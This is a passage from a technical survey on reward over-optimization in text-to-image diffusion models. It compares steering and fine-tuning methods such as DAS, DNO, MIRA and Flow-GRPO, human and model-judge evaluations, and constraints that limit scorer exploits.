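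| Method | Aesthetic (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | FID | LPIPS distance | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.280 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 | 40.23 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.266 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.15 | 0.601 | 38.98 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.271 | 0.793 | 0.242 | 63.31 | 0.643 | 39.51 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.276 | 0.829 | 0.240 | 72.37 | 0.640 | 39.95 |
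| B2Diff | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.279 | 0.965 | 0.241 | 53.32 | 0.647 | 39.79 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.273 | 0.723 | 0.244 | 74.25 | 0.548 | 39.37 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.261 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 37.16 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.278 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.36 | 0.653 | 40.14 |

The methods raise the aesthetic score by nearly the same amount, about half a point, but their ImageReward scores range from 0.676 to 0.998. Only SGPO and B2Diff beat the base model on ImageReward, and no method beat the base model on HPSv2. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce held-out quality well before the target reward becomes extreme, and the level of the target reward does not determine the amount of exploitation.

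Whether over-optimization is detected also depends on the held-out scorer. TDPO and DenseReward both scored higher than the base model on PickScore but lower on HPSv2 and ImageReward, so checking only PickScore would have missed the over-optimization. PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone, so their disagreement suggests that fine-tuning on different human preference data gave them partly different errors.

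Unlike DDPO, DPOK has a KL penalty. It stayed closer to the base model and kept more diversity than DDPO, but its ImageReward score was lower. Similarly, the KL penalty in Lee and colleagues' DRaFT run preserved diversity but not ImageReward.

The match is only approximate. SGPO's aesthetic score is 0.105 below TDPO's, so TDPO has gained about 23% more over the base model. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 0.32 in ImageReward, but it could matter in closer comparisons, such as SGPO against B2Diff. Yan and colleagues also chose both the metrics and the matching point of 6.0, a mild target that gives little evidence of how the methods behave near 7. In a separate test over a range of strengths, they found SGPO largely robust below an aesthetic score of 7 and saw slight degradation late in training, which they consider inevitable.

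DAS is not in this table, and recent base models have been tested less thoroughly. On FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that Best-of-N Guidance scored 0.680 on GenEval against 0.671 for best-of-$n$ with two candidates, and 0.700 against 0.696 with four. These differences could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX toward PickScore and report that SGPO beat Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for this type of model, on all five metrics they measured on unseen prompts. They trained every method for the same number of epochs, which doesn't guarantee equal PickScores. Neither experiment compares DAS with fine-tuning, so the closest matched comparison of the two is still the pair at 7.22 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

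## Judgements by human raters and by model judges

Kim and colleagues report no study in which people rated images made with DAS. They support their claim about human preference with sample images and with scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which can share errors.

Few studies have used human raters. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, describe their human evaluation as the first they know of for search and resampling methods in text-to-image generation. The other studies are smaller or test looser forms of steering. None of them includes DAS or compares several temperatures.

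### Prompt match under best-of-n, SMC and search

Guimarães and Perona's method, PSP, starts from eight random noises and scores the predicted images during denoising. It keeps the best four after a quarter of the steps and the best two after half, then returns the higher-scoring of the two. This takes as many denoising steps as generating four images normally. They compared PSP with best-of-4, with Feynman–Kac steering using four particles, and with DSearch, which draws several continuations from each partly denoised image and keeps the most promising. They used ImageReward as the target for all four methods.

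The 249 raters, recruited online, judged one image per method for each of the 553 GenEval prompts. Three raters answered "Does the image align with the prompt?" for each image, and the majority answer counted. All three agreed on 80.3% of the images.

| Base model | Method | ImageReward (target) | HPSv2 | GenEval | Matches prompt, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Unsteered | −0.159 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 43.1% |
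| SD 1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.273 | 0.542 | 59.4% |
| SD 1.5 | Feynman–Kac steering | 0.640 | 0.261 | 0.531 | 56.9% |
| SD 1.5 | DSearch | 0.783 | 0.275 | 0.506 | 51.4% |
| SD 1.5 | PSP | 0.827 | 0.278 | 0.574 | 62.4% |
| SDXL | Unsteered | 0.431 | 0.275 | 0.529 | 53.1% |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.290 | 0.629 | 68.2% |
| SDXL | Feynman–Kac steering | 1.189 | 0.284 | 0.627 | 67.6% |
| SDXL | DSearch | 1.186 | 0.301 | 0.589 | 64.9% |
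| SDXL | PSP | 1.224 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| SD 3.5 | Unsteered | 1.045 | 0.297 | 0.713 | 78.7% |
| SD 3.5 | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 0.304 | 0.747 | 83.1% |
| SD 3.5 | Feynman–Kac steering | 1.294 | 0.284 | 0.742 | 83.7% |
| SD 3.5 | DSearch | 1.144 | 0.297 | 0.704 | 82.4% |
| SD 3.5 | PSP | 1.380 | 0.306 | 0.747 | 84.1% |

With 553 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Every method beat its base model, by 8 to 19 points on SD 1.5 and 4 to 5 points on the much stronger SD 3.5. This is the best available evidence that steering toward a preference scorer produces images that people also judge to be better, at least on prompt match. PSP came first on all three models, but it led best-of-4 by only one to three points, and on each model that lead could be due to chance.

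On SD 1.5, DSearch got a much higher reward (ImageReward) than best-of-4, but people found that 8 percentage points fewer of its images matched the prompt, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The held-out HPSv2 score did not show this drop and was slightly higher for DSearch. On SDXL, DSearch had the highest HPSv2 score, but people ranked it last among the steered methods. GenEval's object detector ranked the four methods in the same order as people did on both models, so it was a better substitute for human raters on prompt match than HPSv2, the second preference scorer.

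HPSv2 also reflects how an image looks, so DSearch may have made more attractive pictures that matched the prompt less often. The raters' answers could have tested this, because they also had to say whether each image was of good quality. But Guimarães and Perona asked this only to keep opinions about looks out of the first answer, and they published none of the responses.

These methods also steer only mildly, with a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats for best-of-4 and 2.1 for PSP. Good results at such small divergences are weak evidence about the temperatures at which exploits would dominate.

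### Appearance and overall preference

Before that study, Yeh and colleagues had surveyed 101 people about Demon, using Stable Diffusion and SDXL as base models. One part compared the base model with DOODL, which optimizes the starting noise with reward gradients, and with Demon steered toward a scaled sum of four scorers (the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2). The other part compared the base model, Demon steered toward each scorer separately, and Demon steered toward the sum. In each part, participants ranked three sets of images by preference and three by prompt match. A first place earned one point, a second place $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, a third $e^{-2}$ and so on.

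People ranked the images steered toward the sum far above the base model's images, and ranked DOODL's only slightly above the base model's. Among the separate targets, HPSv2 did best on both questions, and it also beat the sum. In Yeh and colleagues' automatic tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the sum gave higher aesthetic, ImageReward and PickScore values than HPSv2 alone, so people's ranking differed from the ordering given by three of the four scorers. Images steered toward the aesthetic score matched their prompts less well than images steered toward the other targets. This fits the automatic results, where steering toward the aesthetic score raised it from 5.34 to 7.35 but left ImageReward at about zero. Three sets of images per question are too few to tell whether these rankings would hold for other prompts.

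*DyMO* (2024) comes closest to a human comparison of steering with fine-tuning. Its training-free method steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward several objectives at once. Using 100 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, 100 participants compared its images with those of the base model, the guidance method FreeDoM, and three models fine-tuned on human preferences (Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and SPO). They said which image they preferred, which looked better and which fitted the text better. According to the paper, its method beat the fine-tuned models. The comparison did not match the methods on a target reward, so it cannot show whether steering exploits a scorer less than fine-tuning does at the same score.

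Human raters see small gains on stronger base models. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025) steered Google's Imagen 3 by trying several strengths of guidance toward the prompt at each denoising step and keeping the one that scored best. Small trained networks scored the noisy latents directly, which avoids scoring a blurry predicted image. Raters preferred the results to ordinary Imagen 3 images in 53.6% of comparisons on one general prompt set and 53.8% on another. With the preference scorer alone, the win rates were 52.1% and 51.4%. The highest win rate was 55.5%, for rendering text with a specialized text scorer added. Papalampidi and colleagues report that the improvements are significant at the 95% level. The method never resamples candidates, so its images probably stay fairly close to what the base model would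 make.

### Model judges

Many papers replace human raters with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Researchers give the model the prompt and one or two images, and ask it to score one or choose between two. It can separately assess different aspects of the same picture, such as whether the objects are well formed and whether the text is right, which a single CLIP-based score cannot do. Since a reported "win rate" may come from human raters or from a model, it helps to check which the paper used.

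In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) trained a language model to choose sampling settings, such as guidance strength and negative prompts, for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their method won up to 73.37% of comparisons according to a vision-language judge and up to 68.12% according to preference scorers, but only up to 59.46% according to people. The training rewards came from preference scorers and a vision-language judge, so the two higher figures partly measure success on the training target. Each figure is a maximum, possibly over different comparisons, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Still, the method's margin above 50% was about 40% as large with people as with the vision-language judge.

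The form of the question also affects how accurately a model judges images. Yeh and colleagues used Gemini and GPT models as the target reward for Demon, asking them to pick the image that best suited, for example, a journalist illustrating an article. They found that the models chose more accurately between two images than when picking eight out of 16, so they broke the selection into pairwise choices. They then checked 16 of the resulting images with PickScore, which rated 14 of them above the unsteered version. PickScore is also a model, so this check did not measure whether people preferred the images.

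### GDRO's corrected score

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, tried to include a model judge's opinion in their evaluation and compared it with people's votes. GDRO is a fine-tuning method, so the study does not test steered sampling, but it does show how well a model judge detects reward hacking. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to render text. The target reward was an optical character recognition (OCR) score from 0 to 1 for how accurately a program reads the text in the image. They compared GDRO with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model trained with Flow-GRPO learned to make the lettering huge and upright, which the program reads easily, while the rest of the picture lost its detail.

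The judge was UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores prompt match, coherence and style from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores into $\hat u$ and defined

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2$$

where $r$ is the target reward. Subtracting 3 magnifies small differences, because $\hat u$ mostly lies between 3 and 4, and the 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. If hacking lowers $\hat u$ faster than it raises $r$, the corrected score falls.

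In the user study, 21 people looked at 20 sets of four images. For each set, they chose the best image on text accuracy, prompt match and general quality, or called a tie among the fine-tuned models.

| Model | OCR score (target) | Judge's prompt match | Votes, prompt match | Votes, quality | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.584 | 3.257 | 26.7% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.276 | 33.1% | 33.8% | 0.570 |
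| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 16.9% | 17.9% | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 0.481 |

(The judge's published scores give GDRO a corrected score of 0.565 instead of 0.570, which does not change the order.)

On text accuracy, 82.6% of the votes were ties, so people hardly noticed the rise in OCR score from 0.87 to 0.95. They did notice the damage to the pictures. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model have the same OCR score, but GDRO received about twice as many votes for both prompt match and quality. This comparison holds the target reward equal, but it is between two fine-tuning methods. The uncertainty is large because the 420 votes cover only 20 image sets and are not independent. The standard error of the 16-point gap in quality votes is between 3 points (if every vote were independent) and 16 points (if everyone agreed on every set).

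The judge detected much less of the decline than people did. It gave the earlier Flow-GRPO model the highest prompt-match score of the four models, while people ranked that model third. From the base model to that checkpoint, $\hat u$ fell by less than 1%, while the share of quality votes fell by almost half.

The corrected score has the same weakness. It ranks the badly hacked Flow-GRPO model (0.481) above the original FLUX.1-dev (0.449), although people chose the original four times as often for quality. The trained models deserve some credit for spelling better, but the ranking also depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3.1 instead of 3 would put the hacked model slightly below the original.

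In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on the GenEval score, and Flow-GRPO's images became nearly flat drawings as its score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and then 0.89. The judge, UnifiedReward, also gave the images higher prompt-match scores, which rose from 3.30 to 3.44 and then 3.45. GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so a flat drawing with the right objects matches them perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore left prompt match out of the correction for this task, but someone had to look at the images first to know that this score was unreliable. The corrected score peaked and then fell back to the base model's level. With prompt match included, it would have kept rising, from 0.438 to 0.507 and then 0.509.

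### What a decisive human test would need

To test whether people see reward hacking in images sampled from the tilted target, a study would show raters a steered and an unsteered image for the same prompt, side by side, unlabeled and in random order. It would repeat this at several temperatures, from high values that tilt the target only mildly down to the small values that DAS uses, to see whether their preference for the steered images first grows and then shrinks.

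Raters should judge appearance and prompt match separately, since for a prompt asking for a cat and a dog, a glowing portrait of the cat alone would look better but match the prompt worse. Asking about appearance before showing the prompt keeps a missing object from affecting that judgement. In the user study of *Semantic Guidance Tuning for Text-To-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), 40 participants picked the highest-quality image before seeing the prompt, then picked the one that followed it best.

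The study should also include a model fine-tuned on the same scorer and stopped when its average target reward equals the sampler's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS and DRaFT are already matched in this way at an aesthetic score of 7.22, but nobody appears to have shown the two sets of images to raters. The study should draw the sampler's final image from the weighted particles, because returning the highest-scoring one strengthens the tilt.

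At mild temperatures, researchers could also include almost exact samples from the target by generating a large pool of base images for each prompt and resampling it with weights proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$. If rewards are Gaussian, 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 370 when the tilt raises the mean reward by one standard deviation, and about 18 when it raises it by two. Comparing the resampled images with the practical sampler's would separate the scorer's errors from the sampling errors.

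The number of prompts matters more than the number of raters, because several votes on one pair of images mostly measure the same thing. With one comparison per prompt, a study needs about 190 prompts to detect a true win rate of 60% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, and about 780 to detect 55%. Most of the win rates on Imagen 3 were below 55%, so a test on a recent base model would need at least that many prompts at each temperature.

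## Constraints added beyond the KL penalty

The tilted target reproduces the scorer's errors, and the temperature determines how much the KL penalty limits them. Researchers have therefore added other safeguards that change the target distribution, the reward, or how the sampler searches.

Which of these constraints helps depends on where the exploits come from. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the scorer overrates images that the base model could easily make, such as the cat portrait with no dog. In the other, the search produces images that the base model would never make. The paper's safeguard addresses only the second kind.

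### Direct Noise Optimization

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) is the gradient search over the noise that Ye and colleagues ran on SDXL. Write $z$ for all the noise the sampler uses and $M(z)$ for the resulting image. DNO draws a random $z$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the reward:

$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\,\nabla_z\, r(M(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is the step size. Tang and colleagues use a 50-step sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and they optimize all of that noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this means adjusting more than 800,000 numbers instead of the 16,384 in the starting noise alone, which makes the reward rise faster.

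DNO has no temperature, so the number of gradient steps determines how far the images move from the base model. When DNO optimized the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the score rose from 5.37 to 5.75 after one minute of optimization per image, 7.20 after three minutes and 8.59 in the longest run. Best-of-$n$ reached 6.53 in ten minutes.

The search can also move $z$ to values that random sampling would almost never produce. A vector of $n$ independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{n}$. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws almost never land near it, so the network never learned to handle it. When Tang and colleagues used the all-zero vector as input to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image showed nothing recognizable.

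A two-dimensional test used a diffusion model trained on points in a ring and a reward for closeness to a point outside it. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. A second test rewarded brightness on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps the duck was white.

### The penalty on unlikely noise

To keep the noise plausible, Tang and colleagues test whether $z$ still looks like a random draw:

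1. Split the $n$ numbers in $z$ into $m$ short vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of length $k$. They recommend $k=2$.
2. Measure how far the average of these vectors is from zero and how far their covariance is from the identity matrix:

$$M_1 = \Big\|\tfrac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad M_2 = \Big\|\tfrac1m\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I_k\Big\|$$

3. Bound the probability that truly random noise would deviate this much:

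$$p_1 = \min\!\big\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\big\}, \qquad p_2 = \min\!\big\{2e^{-\frac m2\left(\max\{\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}\right)^2},\,1\big\}$$

4. Shuffle the numbers in $z$ at random and repeat, using 100 shuffles per gradient step. Shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so a low probability after any shuffle is a warning.

(The paper prints "max" for the outer "min" in step 3, which would keep both bounds from ever falling below 1.) The search then maximizes

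$$r(M(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffles}}\big[\log p_1 + \log p_2\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty slightly slowed the search in the brightness test and in a corresponding test that rewarded darkness for white animals, but the images matched their prompts better throughout. Tang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ for the preference scorers. Optimizing the aesthetic score without the penalty lowered HPSv2 and PickScore, and adding the penalty prevented these drops.

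However, because the penalty averages over random shuffles, it depends only on which numbers $z$ contains and not on their order. Sorting a random noise vector from smallest to largest would leave the expected penalty unchanged, although the result is a smooth ramp that no sampler would draw. The penalty can therefore miss patterns in the noise, which may be why Ye and colleagues saw unnatural fine texture in DNO images despite using it. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* (Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the noise's local statistics with those of a typical Gaussian draw, which should detect more of these patterns.

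### MIRA

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that constraining the noise is not enough because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. Their method penalizes changes in the distribution of images instead. Let $z_0$ be the noise before optimization and $p(x_0\mid z)$ the distribution of images that start from noise $z$. MIRA aims to maximize

$$r(x_0) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big)$$

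The weight $\kappa$, written $\beta$ in the paper, acts as a temperature. The constraint is the usual KL penalty with a different reference: the images the base model makes from one particular starting noise, rather than all the images it can make.

Nobody can compute this divergence for images, so Zhai and colleagues derive a substitute:

1. The KL divergence between two image distributions is at most the KL divergence between the denoising paths that lead to them.
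2. Each denoising step is Gaussian, so up to a constant the log-probability of a path is $-\sum_t \|x_t-\mu_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean of the step that produced $x_t$.
3. The gradient of the step's log-probability, called the score, is $s(x_t\mid z) = -(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Each term of the sum therefore equals $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2$.
4. Subtracting the two log-probabilities gives

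$$\mathrm{KL} \lesssim \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

They absorb the factor of one half into $\kappa$.

The derivation does not fully justify the algorithm. If $z$ is only the starting noise, both paths follow the same rule after the first step, so the path divergence is exactly $\|\mu_\theta(z,T)-\mu_\theta(z_0,T)\|^2/2\sigma_T^2$. Keeping the two starting noises close then limits the change in the images, although the limit may be loose. In the experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues optimize all the noise, which determines the image completely, so the KL divergence between two different results is infinite.

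The published algorithm also computes the sum for $z_0$ once, along the original path, and then holds it constant. A constant has no gradient, so the penalty only pushes the search toward paths with large scores, regardless of the original image. It may still work as a heuristic, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Zhai and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 45 animal prompts. They ran DNO with its noise penalty, so the comparison is with regularized noise optimization.

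| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIPScore (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 5.62 | 24.90 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.34 |
| Best-of-50 | 6.04 | 24.07 |
| DyMO | 5.72 | 25.40 |
| DNO with noise penalty | 9.04 | 22.96 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 |

MIRA has the highest CLIPScore, but it raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points over the base model's 5.37, while DNO raised it by 3.68. DDPO is a fairer comparison because its aesthetic score is nearly the same as MIRA's, and MIRA's CLIPScore is about one point higher than DDPO's.

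In a user study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the target, the figure was 55.75%. For most other comparisons, Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. They told it to avoid oversaturated and oversharpened images, which are typical of DNO, so its verdicts may favour MIRA.

MIRA did less well against DAS, a sampler for the tilted target. With equal computing time and the aesthetic score as the reward, it won 17 of 45 comparisons with eight-particle DAS. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. MIRA won 36 of 45 for brightness and 35 of 45 for darkness, but these rewards contradict the prompts by design.

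Zhai and colleagues also combined MIRA with Feynman–Kac steering by running several denoising paths and periodically keeping the one with the best MIRA objective. The combination beat Feynman–Kac steering alone on 25 of the 45 animal prompts (55.56%). The paper does not name the judge, though it was probably GPT-4o. If the methods were equally good, the combination would win 25 or more prompts about 28% of the time, and the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 41% to 69%. Significance at the 5% level would have required 30 wins. The two methods also had unequal computing time, so the result shows only that the combination is feasible.

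### Optimizing the empty prompt

Another way to prevent noise patterns is to leave the noise random and optimize the vector that represents the empty prompt. Most text-to-image samplers run the network with the user's prompt and with an empty prompt, then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) introduces Null-TTA, which optimizes this vector while penalizing both the KL divergence of each denoising step from the original step and the distance of the vector from its starting value. It then draws several candidates for the next state and keeps the one with the highest look-ahead reward.

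They compared it with DNO and DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using PickScore as the target.

| Method | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.218 | 0.34 | 5.23 | 0.279 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.87 | 5.38 | 0.289 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.40 | 5.08 | 0.290 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.95 | 5.43 | 0.294 |

DNO raised PickScore almost twice as much as DAS did, but its ImageReward barely improved and its aesthetic score fell below the base model's. Null-TTA had the highest scores on all four measures. These results suggest that much of DNO's gain came from patterns specific to PickScore, and that limiting what the search can change removes many of those patterns.

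However, the empty prompt still affects an image's content, so optimizing it could easily turn an image of a cat and a dog into a beautiful image of only a cat. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales describe the directions the empty prompt can move in as semantically coherent, but an image of only a cat is also semantically coherent, so coherence doesn't prevent the dog from being lost.

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) steers Stable Diffusion 3, a newer base model, toward PickScore and reports gains on HPSv2, CLIPScore and VQAScore as well. It measures ImageReward but claims no gain on it.

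### Adding a second reward

If one scorer overrates an image, a second scorer that checks whether the image matches the prompt might correct the error. Kim and colleagues ran DAS on such a mixture, $w$ times the aesthetic score plus $20(1-w)$ times CLIPScore, at $w$ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and plotted the average aesthetic score against the average CLIPScore. DAS had a better trade-off curve than the blended DDPO and AlignProp models, and fine-tuning directly on the equal mixture did not improve on the blended models' curves.

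The factor of 20 brings the two scores to a similar scale, since a CLIPScore of 0.3 becomes 6. The weight $w$ sets how much a higher aesthetic score can make up for a poor match to the prompt. Suppose that leaving out the dog lowers CLIPScore by 0.05. The picture without the dog then needs an aesthetic score $20\cdot0.05\,(1-w)/w$ points higher to get the same combined reward. This is 1 point at $w=0.5$, 0.43 at $w=0.7$ and 0.11 at $w=0.9$, which fits the earlier result that DAS drew the dog consistently only below $w=0.9$.

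More generally, let an exploit score $\Delta_1$ points more than a good image on the first reward and $\Delta_2$ points more on the second. The tilt multiplies the exploit's odds against the good image by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{w\Delta_1 + (1-w)\Delta_2}{\alpha}\right)$$

If the sum in the exponent is negative, a stronger tilt makes the exploit rarer relative to the good image. This requires $\Delta_2$ to be negative and large enough in magnitude to outweigh $\Delta_1$. If both scorers rate the exploit above the good image, no weights between 0 and 1 make the sum negative.

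The table applies this to the three-type population with tilt strength $\beta=3$. The first reward gives ordinary images 5, good images 6 and exploits 7. One set of columns uses the average of the two rewards' scores, and the other uses the lower score.

| Second scorer's values (ordinary, good, exploit) | Exploits, average | Mean $u$, average | Exploits, lower score | Mean $u$, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
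| No second scorer | 58% | 4.42 | 58% | 4.42 |
| 5, 7, 3 (correct) | 0.1% | 6.82 | about 0% | 6.39 |
| 5, 7, 6 (overrates exploits) | 8% | 6.50 | 6% | 6.17 |
| 5, 6.5, 7 (prefers exploits) | 44% | 5.05 | 58% | 4.42 |

A second scorer can therefore help even if it overrates exploits, as long as it still ranks good images above them. In the last row, averaging delays exploits, but they still take over as $\beta$ grows.

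CLIPScore complements the aesthetic predictor well because it takes the prompt into account, while PickScore and HPSv2 are a weaker pair because they share a backbone.

A developer can also combine models that are already fine-tuned on different rewards. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the tilts by $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the same temperature, then

$$p_{pre}(x)\,e^{(w r_1(x)+(1-w)r_2(x))/\alpha} \;\propto\; p_1(x)^{w}\,p_2(x)^{1-w}$$

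*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines two such versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 during denoising. For most weights, its method scores higher than the baselines on both ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer VILA. Both scores are optimization targets, so the result does not show whether the two scorers share errors.

### Rewarding or penalizing uncertainty

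A reward model is least reliable on images unlike its training data. A conservative method would steer toward $\hat r(x) - b(x)$, where $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted reward and $b(x)$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty. One way to estimate $b$ is to train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ. For language models, Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such ensembles help reduce over-optimization.

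The online version of DAS adds $b(x)$ instead, which favors images whose scores are uncertain. The true scorer then rates these images, and the surrogate learns from the ratings. If the surrogate has overrated an image, the next update lowers its prediction. The bonus is therefore useful while a method is still collecting scores, but not when generating the final images, where a penalty would be safer.

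Whether uncertainty is added to the reward as a bonus or subtracted as a penalty matters most at low temperatures, where even a small uncertainty raises or lowers an image's odds by a large factor.

Researchers have combined scorers for image steering without penalizing disagreement, as Yeh and colleagues did when they summed four scorers with Demon. A sum reduces errors that differ between scorers, but an image that three scorers rate highly and one rates very low can still get a high total. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, but it does worse than the average in the three-type example because it also ignores the second scorer's more accurate scores for good images. Neither approach detects an error that all the scorers share.

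### When the base model already makes the exploits

In the three-type population, about one random noise vector in 100 leads to an exploit. These vectors are ordinary Gaussian draws, so DNO's penalty doesn't exclude them. A perfect search over plausible noise would find the image with the highest reward, as the tilt does when $\beta\to\infty$, so every image would be an exploit, with a mean quality of 3. In one example from Zhai and colleagues that looks like this kind of failure, DNO was given a prompt for a fly and produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly.

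Even with an exact KL divergence, MIRA could reduce these exploits only by steering less, which also reduces the number of good images. To make exploits rarer relative to good images, a method has to change the reward or use other information about quality.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on exploits the base model already makes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise penalty in DNO | The noise the search can reach | None |
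| MIRA | The reference distribution in the KL penalty | Fewer, along with fewer good images |
| Optimizing the empty prompt | What the search can change | None, apart from its KL penalty |
| Second reward | The reward | Removes them if it ranks good images far enough above them |
| Penalty on disagreement | The reward | Reduces them if the scorers disagree about them |
| Upper-confidence bonus | The reward, while collecting scores | May increase them |

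The uncertainty bonus may increase exploits because they are rare, and the surrogate is uncertain about the scores of images it has seldom seen. In online DAS, the same flawed scorer then rates these images and would give them high scores again. If people rated them instead, searching for uncertain cases would help correct the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues took a similar approach when they collected labels for answers that a tilted model was likely to give.
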